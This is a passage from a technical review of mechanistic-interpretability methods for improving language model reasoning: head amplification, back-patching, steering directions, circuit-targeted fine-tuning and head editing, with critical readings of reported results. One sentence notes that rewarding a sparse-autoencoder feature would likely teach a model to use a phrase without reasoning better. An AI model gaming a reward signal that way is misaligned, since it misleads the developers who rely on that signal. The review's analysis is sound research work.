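Rai and colleagues turned this into a method called RASteer, for ranking and steering. They first score every component on labelled training prompts and group the components by how many of the four sub-tasks they do well on. Within each group, they rank components by how reliably they promote the correct token, using precision (the share of a component's promotions that are correct), recall (the share of correct tokens that it promotes), or F1, which combines the two. All three measures worked to some degree, and F1 worked best. They then multiply the outputs of the top components by a number between 1.1 and 2.0, which they chose for each model using a separate set of labelled prompts.

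Amplifying its ten best heads raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on all four sub-tasks, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Amplifying neurons helped much less. Because the same heads and multiplier apply to every prompt, the method doesn't require the right answer at run time. It also can't work just by making longer tokens more likely, since that would have caused errors on the easy prompts.

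The team also traced a circuit for each sub-task with activation patching and amplified the heads that mattered most in it. This more thorough search worked about as well as RASteer in models above a billion parameters but mostly failed in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy, but also amplifying five circuit heads that act at earlier tokens cut it to 4%. A head can be necessary for a computation and still be a bad one to amplify, because later components depend on its output having the usual strength. More than one set of heads can also correct the errors. In Pythia 6.9B, a public research model, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%.

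To look for side effects, the team amplified the top 20 heads while three models worked on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. CodeLlama solved one problem fewer (30.48% to 29.87%), Pythia one more (10.36% to 10.97%) and Llama 2 nine more (11.58% to 17.07%). The experiment doesn't show whether better parentheses caused Llama 2's gain. With up to 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama and Pythia lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points.

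They also tried the method on arithmetic with two whole numbers, amplifying 30 heads ranked by recall:

| Operation | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 25.41% → 31.66% | 82.33% → 84.33% |
| Subtraction | 0.00% → 2.50% | 87.91% → 88.00% |
| Multiplication | 14.41% → 34.66% | 74.08% → 80.08% |
| Division | 19.91% → 34.75% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

Pythia had the largest gain, 20.25 points on multiplication, but it still gets about two thirds of those problems wrong. GPT-2 XL improved only at division, by four points. Llama 3, the strongest of the three, gained about 2.5 points on average. Arithmetic probably needs intermediate results that amplification near the output cannot supply, while counting a few parentheses seems to need only one good attention head.

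Rai and colleagues warn that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works. Within each sub-task, the prompts differ only in a three-digit number, so the test prompts are nearly identical to the training prompts. The method also assumes that components' contributions add up, which ignores components that suppress others. The researchers compared the method with circuits but not with fine-tuning or with a prompt that shows a few correct examples. For parentheses, a short program that counts open brackets would be right every time. Still, the study shows that a model can fail at something one of its parts already does well, and that a general setting chosen in advance can sometimes fix this.

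### Moving a fact to an earlier layer

Answering a question that joins two facts is closer to what most people mean by reasoning. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. Models often recall each fact correctly on its own but still get the combined question wrong.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Hopping Too Late* that the model finds the bridge entity too late. If "John Lennon" appears only in the middle layers and the fact about his wife is in earlier ones, the model can't look up that fact. To see when the entity appears, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into another prompt to make the model describe it in words. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was first readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer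 11.9 when it didn't. But the delay was much smaller in some of the six models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

Back-patching is a more direct test of the idea. The researcher runs the question once, copies the vector at one token from a late layer into an earlier layer at the same token, and lets the model continue from there. The model can then use the earlier layers again with the bridge entity already represented in the vector. Depending on the model and the token, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong.

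Those percentages should be read with caution because they include every question that at least one pair of layers fixed. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, and only someone who knows the answer can tell which one to use. Biran and colleagues also report that all the correct answers stayed correct, but they required only one pair of layers to preserve each answer, so the result doesn't show that back-patching is harmless. They say it is not a practical method. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a repair that permanently edits attention weights. It needs only one example, but that example has to include the second question with the bridge entity filled in.

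Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Patching*, tried to patch without needing to know the correct answer. They always copied hidden states from layer 15 to layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, and trained a classifier to decide which tokens to patch. The model's accuracy on two-fact questions rose from 18.45% to 23.63%. They apparently tested on the same 1,024 questions they used to train the classifier, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

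The classifier usually patched every token except one or two, such as the marker at the start of the text, so a fixed rule would have done almost the same. Copying almost everything from layer 15 back to layer 8 amounts to running the layers in between twice, much as a looped transformer does. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from extra computation, whether or not the model identified the bridge entity late.

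### Other reasons for losing the second fact

When Gemma answered "Florida" to the question about Tampa, it had found the bridge entity but gave it as the final answer. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found that Llama 2 7B often does this too. They gave it 568 prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", for which the right answer is Leopold. It chose the right person 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity (here Mozart's mother, Maria) 42.4% of the time. When it was wrong, late layers drew more strongly on the word "mother", where the model had already worked out "Maria". This raised the score of "Leopold" but raised that of "Maria" more, a pattern also seen in the parentheses example.

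One repair adds a small trained attention layer and runs the model twice. On the second pass, the added layer gives an early layer access to the late layers' vectors from the first pass. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-fact questions from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models improved by 31 to 34 percentage points. The method doesn't require anyone to know the answer at run time or choose which vector to move.

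However, the comparison is with models that had no training on these tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples might have helped as much. Some evidence suggests that the design matters. When Yu and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to add numbers, one layer with back attention reached 93.8%, against 83.8% for one layer without it and 92.5% for two ordinary layers. In an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, back attention worked less well the later the layer where it was trained, from layer 6 on, which would make sense if the benefit came from reusing early layers. Neither result shows how much of the 36-point gain on factual questions is due to the design.

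The account in which a model resolves one fact after another may also be too simple. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions that require combining up to four facts. On four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at the last token at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name (layer 5.61). They did not see this reversal on two-fact questions. They propose that early layers loosely recall many related entities, including the answer, and later attention selects one. If so, back-patching might work by strengthening the early recall.

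An early answer can be readable without having much effect. When Liu and colleagues corrupted early activations, the performance of GPT-J, an older and weaker model, fell more if the corruption was at the last few tokens than if it was at the subject. Llama 3's performance fell much less. So in Llama 3, the model with the four-fact result, the early answer seems to be mostly a preliminary guess that the model could do without. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier findings that later layers often fail to use a bridge entity the model has already retrieved.

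Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested which form the bridge entity has to take. A model fine-tuned to say that someone is now a citizen of Japan learns to repeat this but may still name her old country's head of state. Shi replaced the vector at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" with the original model's vector for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on how developers had taught the new fact. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. A separate test on unedited facts showed that the insertion must happen by the middle layers.

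This is better evidence than the original back-patching result, because Shi chose the vector without looking at the final answer and checked that the wrong vectors didn't work. It still requires someone to know the bridge entity and where the question refers to it. Shi therefore builds the correction into the fine-tuning, with a method called LEGIBLE that adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

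$$L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\|h(d)-e\|^2}{\|e\|^2}$$

Here $d$ is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, $h(d)$ is the model's vector at the end of that phrase, and $e$ is the original model's vector for "Japan". A second penalty keeps the vectors for the same phrase unchanged when it names other people. On 213 questions that use an edited fact as the first step, accuracy was 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LEGIBLE. The original model answered 54% of these questions correctly with the old facts.

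The repair works one fact at a time and damages some of the model's other knowledge. Shi tested facts about other people, such as their citizenship, that the models knew before the edit. After an edit with LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5 still got 66% of these right and Llama 3 got 46%. Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage, leaving them at 42% and 26%.

Moving a vector between layers is unlikely to be enough if training never taught the model to combine the facts involved. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that could name someone's friend and give that friend's birthday, yet almost always failed to give "the birthday of X's friend" for people in a held-out group.

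### One direction for recall and reasoning

Repairing separate facts is slow work, so a single setting that improved reasoning in general would be much more useful. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report something like this. They collected questions that mostly need reasoning ($R$) and questions that mostly need memory ($M$), recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

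$$r=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h(x)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}h(x),\qquad h'=h+\alpha r$$

Adding $r$ with a positive $\alpha$ should move the model towards reasoning, and a negative $\alpha$ towards recall. GPT-4o sorted the questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, into the two groups. The other datasets went into one group as a whole. These are some of the results for four models without instruction training, in per cent before and after steering:

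| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA (facts) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Hong and colleagues steered recall questions one way and reasoning questions the other, so they used each test question's type, though not its answer. They also tuned the steering strength on validation questions. Because a strength near zero changes almost nothing, tuning makes lower performance unlikely even for a useless direction. A random direction tuned the same way would be a good control.

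Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, where steering towards recall and towards reasoning both helped. The gains on PopQA and GSM8K are between 0.8 and 4.1 points. One possible explanation is that models without instruction training sometimes fail to pick an option, and steering makes them pick one more often. Comparing how many valid answers they gave before and after steering would test this.

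Accuracy on the recall half of MMLU-Pro rose steadily as the researchers lowered $\alpha$, so a developer who fixed it at a value good for reasoning would lose some factual recall. A system that set $\alpha$ automatically would first have to recognise the type of each question.

A smaller test used 184 questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. Steering towards the labelled side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. In one case, the model had reasoned that a sound with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. After steering towards recall, it correctly said that the speed doesn't change. But accuracy started at 0 only because the test was limited to questions the model had got wrong. Many MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, and random guessing would get about a tenth of those right. The test also doesn't measure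 how many correct answers the same steering would make wrong.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated the separation on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and found a direction that separated 400 maths and trivia questions of similar length with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.99, so the direction might represent little more than the difference between maths problems and trivia. Hong and colleagues have evidence against this explanation, because their direction works across subjects and in both English and Chinese, and it tracks GPT-4o's scores within MMLU-Pro.

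Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on maths. The two versions' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees. They were much more similar than random directions in 1,024 dimensions would be, but a developer would still have to find the direction again after each round of training.

Later uses of such directions have given weak results. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied the vectors from MMLU-Pro to questions about idioms. In one set of recall tasks, steering towards recall raised accuracy by 0.31 to 1.64 points, but steering towards reasoning also raised it, by 0.64 to 1.35 points. If the direction switched the model between recall and reasoning, steering towards reasoning should have lowered accuracy on these tasks.

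Amplifying features from a sparse autoencoder worked less well on harder problems. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took the three features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B that looked most like reasoning features and amplified them one at a time. Two of them lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0%, and the third left it unchanged. All three lowered accuracy on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. Zhijing Jin, who co-wrote the single-direction paper, now warns against reading too much into a clean separation. In their talk *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Abir Harrasse point out that high-dimensional activations are easy to separate even for random labels. They leave open whether the single-direction result holds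 for larger models and longer reasoning.

### Would writing out the steps do as well?

Written reasoning usually does better than patching on questions that join two facts. When Jan and colleagues asked the same Llama 2 model to reason in writing, it answered 27.44% correctly, compared with 23.63% with patching. Biran and colleagues also expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching when the only goal is a correct answer. Once the model has written an intermediate answer such as "John Lennon", the name is part of the input, so every layer can use it.

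The same may be true of Shi's edited facts. Shi's tests required the model to answer without a chain of thought. After editing, the models recalled the new fact at least 97% of the time, and the original models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts. A model that wrote down "Japan" before naming the head of state might therefore score above LEGIBLE's 71%, unless the edit had damaged the second fact.

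Hong and colleagues don't compare their direction with a prompt that asks for careful reasoning, and they say it is unclear whether the direction would help a model that already writes out its steps. The second question is the most important one for current models, which usually write a lot before they answer. Steering could still be worthwhile where speed matters, because adding a vector takes almost no time and back attention needs only a second pass through the model, while writing out the steps may take hundreds of passes. But a developer who used back attention to save time would give up the written steps, which a person or a monitor could check.

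## Does finding a circuit make training more effective?

A developer who has found the components behind an ability could train those components. The improvement would be permanent and need no extra computation at run time. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this training might make the model more accurate, need fewer examples, or do less damage to the model's other abilities.

### Does fine-tuning build on existing circuits?

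The case for targeted training starts from the observation that ordinary fine-tuning often seems to strengthen circuits a model already has. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined entity tracking, the ability to remember, for example, which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics are much better at this than the original model. The study found that the original and fine-tuned models use mostly the same circuit for the task, and that it tracks the position of the correct object. When the researchers ran only this circuit in the fine-tuned models, it performed the task better than the whole original model did.

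Reasoning models provide some further support. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the layers most important for maths stay the same after pretraining, and that directions for backtracking already exist in models without reasoning training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports something similar for a fault, the tendency to switch to an answer suggested by a cue in the prompt. In each base model examined, the strongest of three attention heads that read the cue already ranked first or second in its range of layers for attention to the cued letter. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not patch single heads in the base models.

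Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on arithmetic it did badly, such as adding and subtracting numbers up to 300, on which it scored 18.3% before training. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between components changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the result as a new circuit. The changes also depend on the training method. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that training on written solutions adds many attention heads to a model's reasoning circuits, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers, adds far fewer.

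The premise seems to hold best when the model is already fairly good at the task. Even then, it supports targeting less than it appears to, because if ordinary fine-tuning already strengthens the right circuit, targeting may be unnecessary. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that the gains from reinforcement learning are spread across the whole network. If so, training only a small part of it would miss some of them.

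### Finding the token where a solution goes wrong

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (CCA; Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to turn the premise into a training method for reasoning. Like the parentheses repair, CCA assumes that sound and faulty components compete inside a model. It is designed to strengthen the sound ones permanently.

The experiments used GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths problems into 100 templates whose details can vary. Each template has 50 versions, split into 26 for training, 4 for validation and 20 for the final test. Each model trained only on templates that it got right less than 80% of the time.

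For every training problem, the method needs one right and one wrong solution from the same model. The model first writes a solution by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable token. If the answer is right, the team samples less probable tokens to get a wrong solution, and if it is wrong, they sample to get a right one. They drop the problem if the model never produces both a right and a wrong solution.

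The next step is to find the pivotal token, where the outcome turns. Let $f$ be the final answer the model reaches when it completes a partial solution greedily. In a wrong solution made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the token $y_k$ is pivotal if

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\in A_{\text{right}}\quad\text{and}\quad f(y_1,\dots,y_k)\in A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the right and wrong final answers. The team finds it by giving the model one more token of the wrong solution at a time and letting it finish. When the sampled solution is the right one, they look for the token that turns a wrong outcome into a right one.

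One problem involves 67 fourth graders, 38 of them girls, and some absences. Gemma-2-9B's right and wrong solutions first differ after "girls", where one has a comma and the other a full stop. The prefix method, a simpler version of CCA, would choose this token. But the model still reaches the right answer after the full stop, so the punctuation doesn't cause the error. The solution then calculates that there are 29 boys, mentions that 6 girls were absent, and continues with "but". The model gets the problem right if the next word is "the" and wrong if it is "no", which presumably starts a claim that no boys were absent.

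The training example therefore consists of the text up to "but", the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no". The arithmetic up to that point is correct, and Prakash and colleagues found that most of these models' errors were in logic rather than calculation. Gemma also solved this problem correctly with greedy decoding. Training on the example strengthens a preference the model already has, so any benefit must appear on similar problems where that preference is weaker.

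### Choosing the components to train

CCA then looks for components that favour "the" over "no". It treats the query, key and value parts of attention heads separately: queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Each of these parts, and each MLP neuron, gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the method changes its output $h_i$ to

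$$h_i'=(1+m_i)\,h_i$$

A value of 0 leaves the component alone and a value of 1 doubles its output. The method learns the mask by minimising

$$L=-\big(\text{logit}_{\text{desired}}-\text{logit}_{\text{undesired}}\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The first term rewards a larger lead for the desired token, and the second penalizes each selected component by $\lambda$. Roughly, the mask includes a component if doubling it increases the lead by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.005, one of the values the team tried, the mask would include a head that adds 0.03 to the lead but not a neuron that adds 0.001.

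Finally, the team returns all outputs to their normal strength and trains the selected components for up to 50 steps, with everything else frozen. The training objective is again the desired token's lead. CCA trains on only one choice per problem, rather than teaching the model to reproduce every token of a solution as ordinary fine-tuning does.

### What the mask adds

Prakash and colleagues also trained the models on the same pivotal tokens without a mask, so that any component could change. This shows how much of the gain comes from finding the token and how much from finding the circuit.

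They also compared CCA with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W'=W+BA$$

The rank $r$, which is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, sets how many new parameters there are to train. These are the gains on 2,000 test problems, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over three random seeds for CCA:

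| Model | Accuracy before | CCA with mask | CCA without mask | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 7.4 ± 1.5 | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 11.4 ± 1.0 | 12.1 ± 0.9 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 4.4 ± 0.5 | 4.2 ± 0.6 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 5.5 ± 0.6 | 6.7 ± 1.2 | 0.7 |

The mask helped slightly in two models and hurt slightly in the other two, but no difference was larger than the spread between seeds. With the prefix method's cruder tokens, the mask did harm in one case, where Gemma-2-2B improved much less with it (2.9 points) than without it (9.1 points).

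Using pivotal tokens instead of prefix tokens helped in every comparison, adding 2.2 to 3.0 points without the mask and 1.8 to 8.5 points with it, from almost the same number of examples. But finding pivotal tokens requires only a way to generate text and a list of correct answers. It doesn't involve looking inside the model, so the part of CCA that works most reliably isn't mechanistic interpretability.

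LoRA did better than CCA on two models and worse on the other two. The comparison is loose because LoRA was trained on the ordinary training problems, not on pivotal tokens, and the team doesn't report the spread of LoRA's scores. For OLMo-2-7B, the best of eight learning rates gave 74.6% and the worst gave 44.2%, far below the 73.9% the model scored before training. Fine-tuning on school maths shouldn't make a model so much worse at school maths, so the LoRA baseline may be weak. Applying LoRA to the pivotal tokens would have been a fairer test, but the team decided against it because those tokens are a core part of CCA and there are too few of them for LoRA.

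The mask could still be useful if it protected the model's other abilities, so the team tested the models on two parts of MMLU (science and humanities), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). With pivotal tokens, no score fell by more than 0.6 points, with or without the mask. LoRA's largest drop was 2.0 points, on TruthfulQA with Gemma-2-2B. The mask did help with the cruder prefix tokens. Gemma-2-9B's TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and 0.4 points with it. A mask may therefore limit the damage when the training examples are poor.

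The masks are also less sparse than the reported percentages suggest. Prakash and colleagues report that CCA updates 0.17% of the components in Gemma-2-9B and 1.59% in Gemma-2-2B, but they count a neuron and one part of an attention head equally, though the part of the head has far more weights. Gemma-2-2B has 208 query heads, and the mask selects 180 of them on average. In Gemma-2-9B it selects 337 of 672, and the selected components hold roughly 7% of all the weights, going by the model's published dimensions. A mask that includes most of a model's query heads is hard to call a circuit for school maths. The number of neurons selected in Gemma-2-9B also varied widely (649 ± 449).

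Prakash and colleagues did not compare their masks with random ones of the same size.

### Training a random part of the model instead

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, ran this control on a different task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 500 examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They trained either the 30% of the parameters that a circuit-finding method ranked highest, a random 30%, or all of them. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, because it rises if training damages the model's general language ability. Before training, the model scored 41.3% on BoolQ and had a perplexity of 11.05.

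| Circuit-finding method | Accuracy: circuit | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: all weights | Perplexity: circuit | Perplexity: random | Perplexity: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 12.1 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 12.0 | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% | 14.1 | 13.8 | 22.0 |

The best circuit beat the random selection by 3.0 points, but with only 300 test questions, chance could move any of these accuracies by about five points. Over 16 combinations of selection method and model, the average difference was −0.1 points. Perplexity stayed fairly low whichever 30% the team trained, so freezing the other 70% is what protected the model.

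This evidence is negative and the best controlled on the question, but it doesn't settle the matter for CCA. All these runs used a single seed, and BoolQ needs little multi-step reasoning. A random 30% of a model also probably contains enough of any circuit to learn the task, while a random 0.17% might do much worse.

The circuit rankings were useful when the team used them to decide what to delete. The choice of components matters less in training, presumably because the weights that can still change make up for a poor selection. After 30% of it was pruned, the model kept 98.6% of its BoolQ accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking and 51.9% with random pruning. A standard gradient-based score that involves no circuit did best, at 102.7%. Across ten ways of ranking components, those that did better on a patching test of faithfulness tended to do worse at pruning (rank correlation −0.78). The team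 warns that this correlation comes from one model and one task, but it is a good reason not to assume that the components that best explain a model's behavior are the best ones to target.

Different methods can also find different circuits for the same behaviour. On a well-studied GPT-2 task, one method's circuit passed both of the team's faithfulness tests, but its top components included none of the heads that earlier researchers had identified. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey recommends this kind of targeted training, acknowledge that the field has no standard benchmark for judging whether a method has located the right components. Researchers still train components chosen by such methods. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), for example, adapts a Llama model to languages with little training data by updating about 2.4% of its parameters, in heads found by a version of the method used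 on the GPT-2 task.

### Giving more capacity to the layers that change most

Wang and colleagues used circuits to choose whole layers instead of single components. Their method, CircuitLoRA, gives the chosen layers a higher LoRA rank, and so more trainable parameters. They first fine-tune the model, compare its circuits before and after, and pick the five layers (out of 24) whose connections changed most. They then fine-tune the original model again, with rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others. The control, RandomLoRA, gives the higher rank to five random layers.

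These are the accuracies of Pythia 1.4B on five tasks, each averaged over five seeds. The last column shows how fast the chosen layers learned compared with the other layers:

| Task | LoRA, rank 16 | Random layers | CircuitLoRA | Relative learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication and division | 95.50% | 95.50% | 96.00% | 0.7 |
| Linear functions | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.3 |
| Least common multiple | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 1.3 |
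| Sums and differences up to 300 | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% | 1.3 or 1.7 |
| Number sequences | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% | 2.0 |

CircuitLoRA beats the random layers on every task here, on four other ranges of sums and differences, and with higher ranks. Its average lead across the 18 comparisons is 3.2 points. Unlike CCA's results, these include the right kind of control. CircuitLoRA also uses fewer trainable parameters than rank-16 LoRA.

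The learning rates make the result harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues tuned a separate rate for the chosen layers. The lead over random layers is largest where that rate is highest (10.5 points on number sequences) and smallest where it is lowest (0.5 points on multiplication and division). They do not say whether the random layers had the same rates. If those layers learned at the standard rate, much of the advantage could come from faster training. The lead could also vary because some tasks left more room for improvement than others. On multiplication, the model already scored above 95% with ordinary LoRA.

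The method also requires an initial round of fine-tuning to choose which layers get a higher rank. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, Wang and colleagues partly avoided this by choosing the layers from the combined circuits for addition and multiplication. This gave 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% using random layers. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers, so giving those layers a higher rank on every task might work nearly as well without any circuits.

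All of these tasks require the model to give a number without writing out steps, and Pythia 1.4B is a small, old model. It is still unknown whether the choice of layers matters for a model that writes long solutions.

### Editing the heads behind overly short reasoning

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) tried to fix a fault in models that usually write long solutions. They studied three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. These models sometimes wrote very little before answering, and they were less accurate than usual on those problems, even though one would expect problems with short solutions to be easier.

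The team collected the models' solutions to 1,000 GSM8K problems and separated those with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning from those with fewer than 100. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for short solutions from the average for long ones, which gives a direction $v$ for reasoning length. (One can also steer a model along $v$ while it runs.) They then scored each attention head by how strongly its average output $\bar C_h$ in short solutions points the opposite way:

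$$s_h=-\,\bar C_h\cdot\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. They took the 2% of heads with the highest scores and changed the matrix $W_o$ through which each writes to the residual stream:

$$W_o\leftarrow W_o\,(I-\hat v\hat v^{\top})$$

This edit changes about 0.1% of the model's weights, involves no training, and stops these heads from writing anything along the length direction. It removes their pushes towards both longer and shorter reasoning, so it lengthens solutions only because the selected heads mostly pushed towards shorter reasoning.

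Here are some of the accuracies before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | GSM8K | Elementary maths (MMLU) | Hardest level of MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 90.80% → 93.50% | 95.08% → 96.53% | 90.25% → 91.15% |
| 8B | 82.26% → 88.97% | 96.01% → 96.08% | 85.49% → 85.91% |
| 1.5B | 79.15% → 83.34% | 68.52% → 86.24% | 75.48% → 74.94% |

The improvement on GSM8K is much larger than the variation between runs, but the team also took the direction from this dataset. Over all five benchmarks and three models, the average gain is 2.43 points. Almost half of that comes from the smallest model's gain of 17.72 points in elementary maths, and without that result the average is 1.3 points. The team found that this model had sometimes failed to follow the multiple-choice format, and that the edit made it do so more reliably.

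Sun, Yan and Weng emphasize the shortest solutions, where accuracy rose more. For the 8B model on MATH-500, accuracy on the shortest fifth of solutions rose from 88.3% to 94.4%. But the model's overall accuracy rose by only 0.34 points, so accuracy on the other four fifths must have fallen by about one point. The edit changes which solutions are the shortest, so some of the errors may simply have moved to longer solutions.

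The experiments don't include a control with random heads. They also don't test the simplest alternative, which is adding "Please reason step by step" to the prompt. The team deliberately left that phrase out of every prompt to measure what the models do without being asked. A developer would want to know whether adding it fixes overly short reasoning just as well.

*RESCUE* (2026) also removes harmful contributions, but targets errors in general. It learns a mask that switches off a few units, without changing the model's weights. The search for the mask starts from reference answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses with those units switched off, and the method adjusts the mask based on the results. This addresses a weakness of CCA, which chooses components by their effect on the next token rather than on the whole solution.

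### Choosing training data and rewards

Circuits could also help developers choose what to train on. To find the heads that matter for maths, *CircuitSeer* (2025) makes one head at a time spread its attention indiscriminately and measures how much worse the model predicts a set of maths solutions. It then uses the heads that matter most to score possible training examples. *AIR* (2025) disables the 5% of heads in Qwen2.5-7B that are most involved in retrieving information from earlier text, and compares the weakened model with the original. Examples on which the weakened model does much worse presumably depend on those heads, so *AIR* selects these examples to train a larger model. Within each solution, it gives double weight to the 20% of steps that depend most on the heads.

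Choosing training examples by disabling heads is a sensible use of imperfect knowledge, because training can still correct for a rough choice. But difficult or unusual text may become harder to predict no matter which heads one disables. A convincing test would compare these examples with ones chosen by disabling random heads, and with ones chosen only for their difficulty.

Using internal features as rewards is riskier. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected partial solutions that a model had written during reinforcement learning and sorted them into high-reward and low-reward groups. They trained a reward-informed sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations, hoping to find features of good reasoning. Its features separated the two groups with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0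 is none), while an ordinary SAE scored 0.01. But the team found that most of the difference was whether the solution looked complete.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* suggests why this happens. When good reasoning tends to come with a recurring word or phrase, an SAE can represent that phrase with a single feature and miss the rest of the reasoning, which is spread over many directions. A developer who rewarded such a feature would probably get a model that uses the phrase more often but doesn't reason any better.

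## Can long reasoning be steered or stopped from the inside?

The repairs described so far mostly act on a short answer, such as a run of closing parentheses or the name of John Lennon's wife. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought with checking and backtracking, offer no obvious place to intervene. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) found in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, writes about 4,300 tokens on average for a MATH-500 problem and 6,800 for a graduate-level science question. An attribution graph explains one token, but a decision to abandon an approach may build up over several hundred, leaving no single position at which to look for its circuit.

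Researchers have therefore looked for something coarser. Some try to find a direction in the activations that controls a whole kind of behaviour, such as backtracking. Others train a probe to follow whether the model has reached the right answer yet. (Deleting or resampling sentences can show which ones mattered, but it doesn't offer a way to change what the model does next.)

### Making a model backtrack

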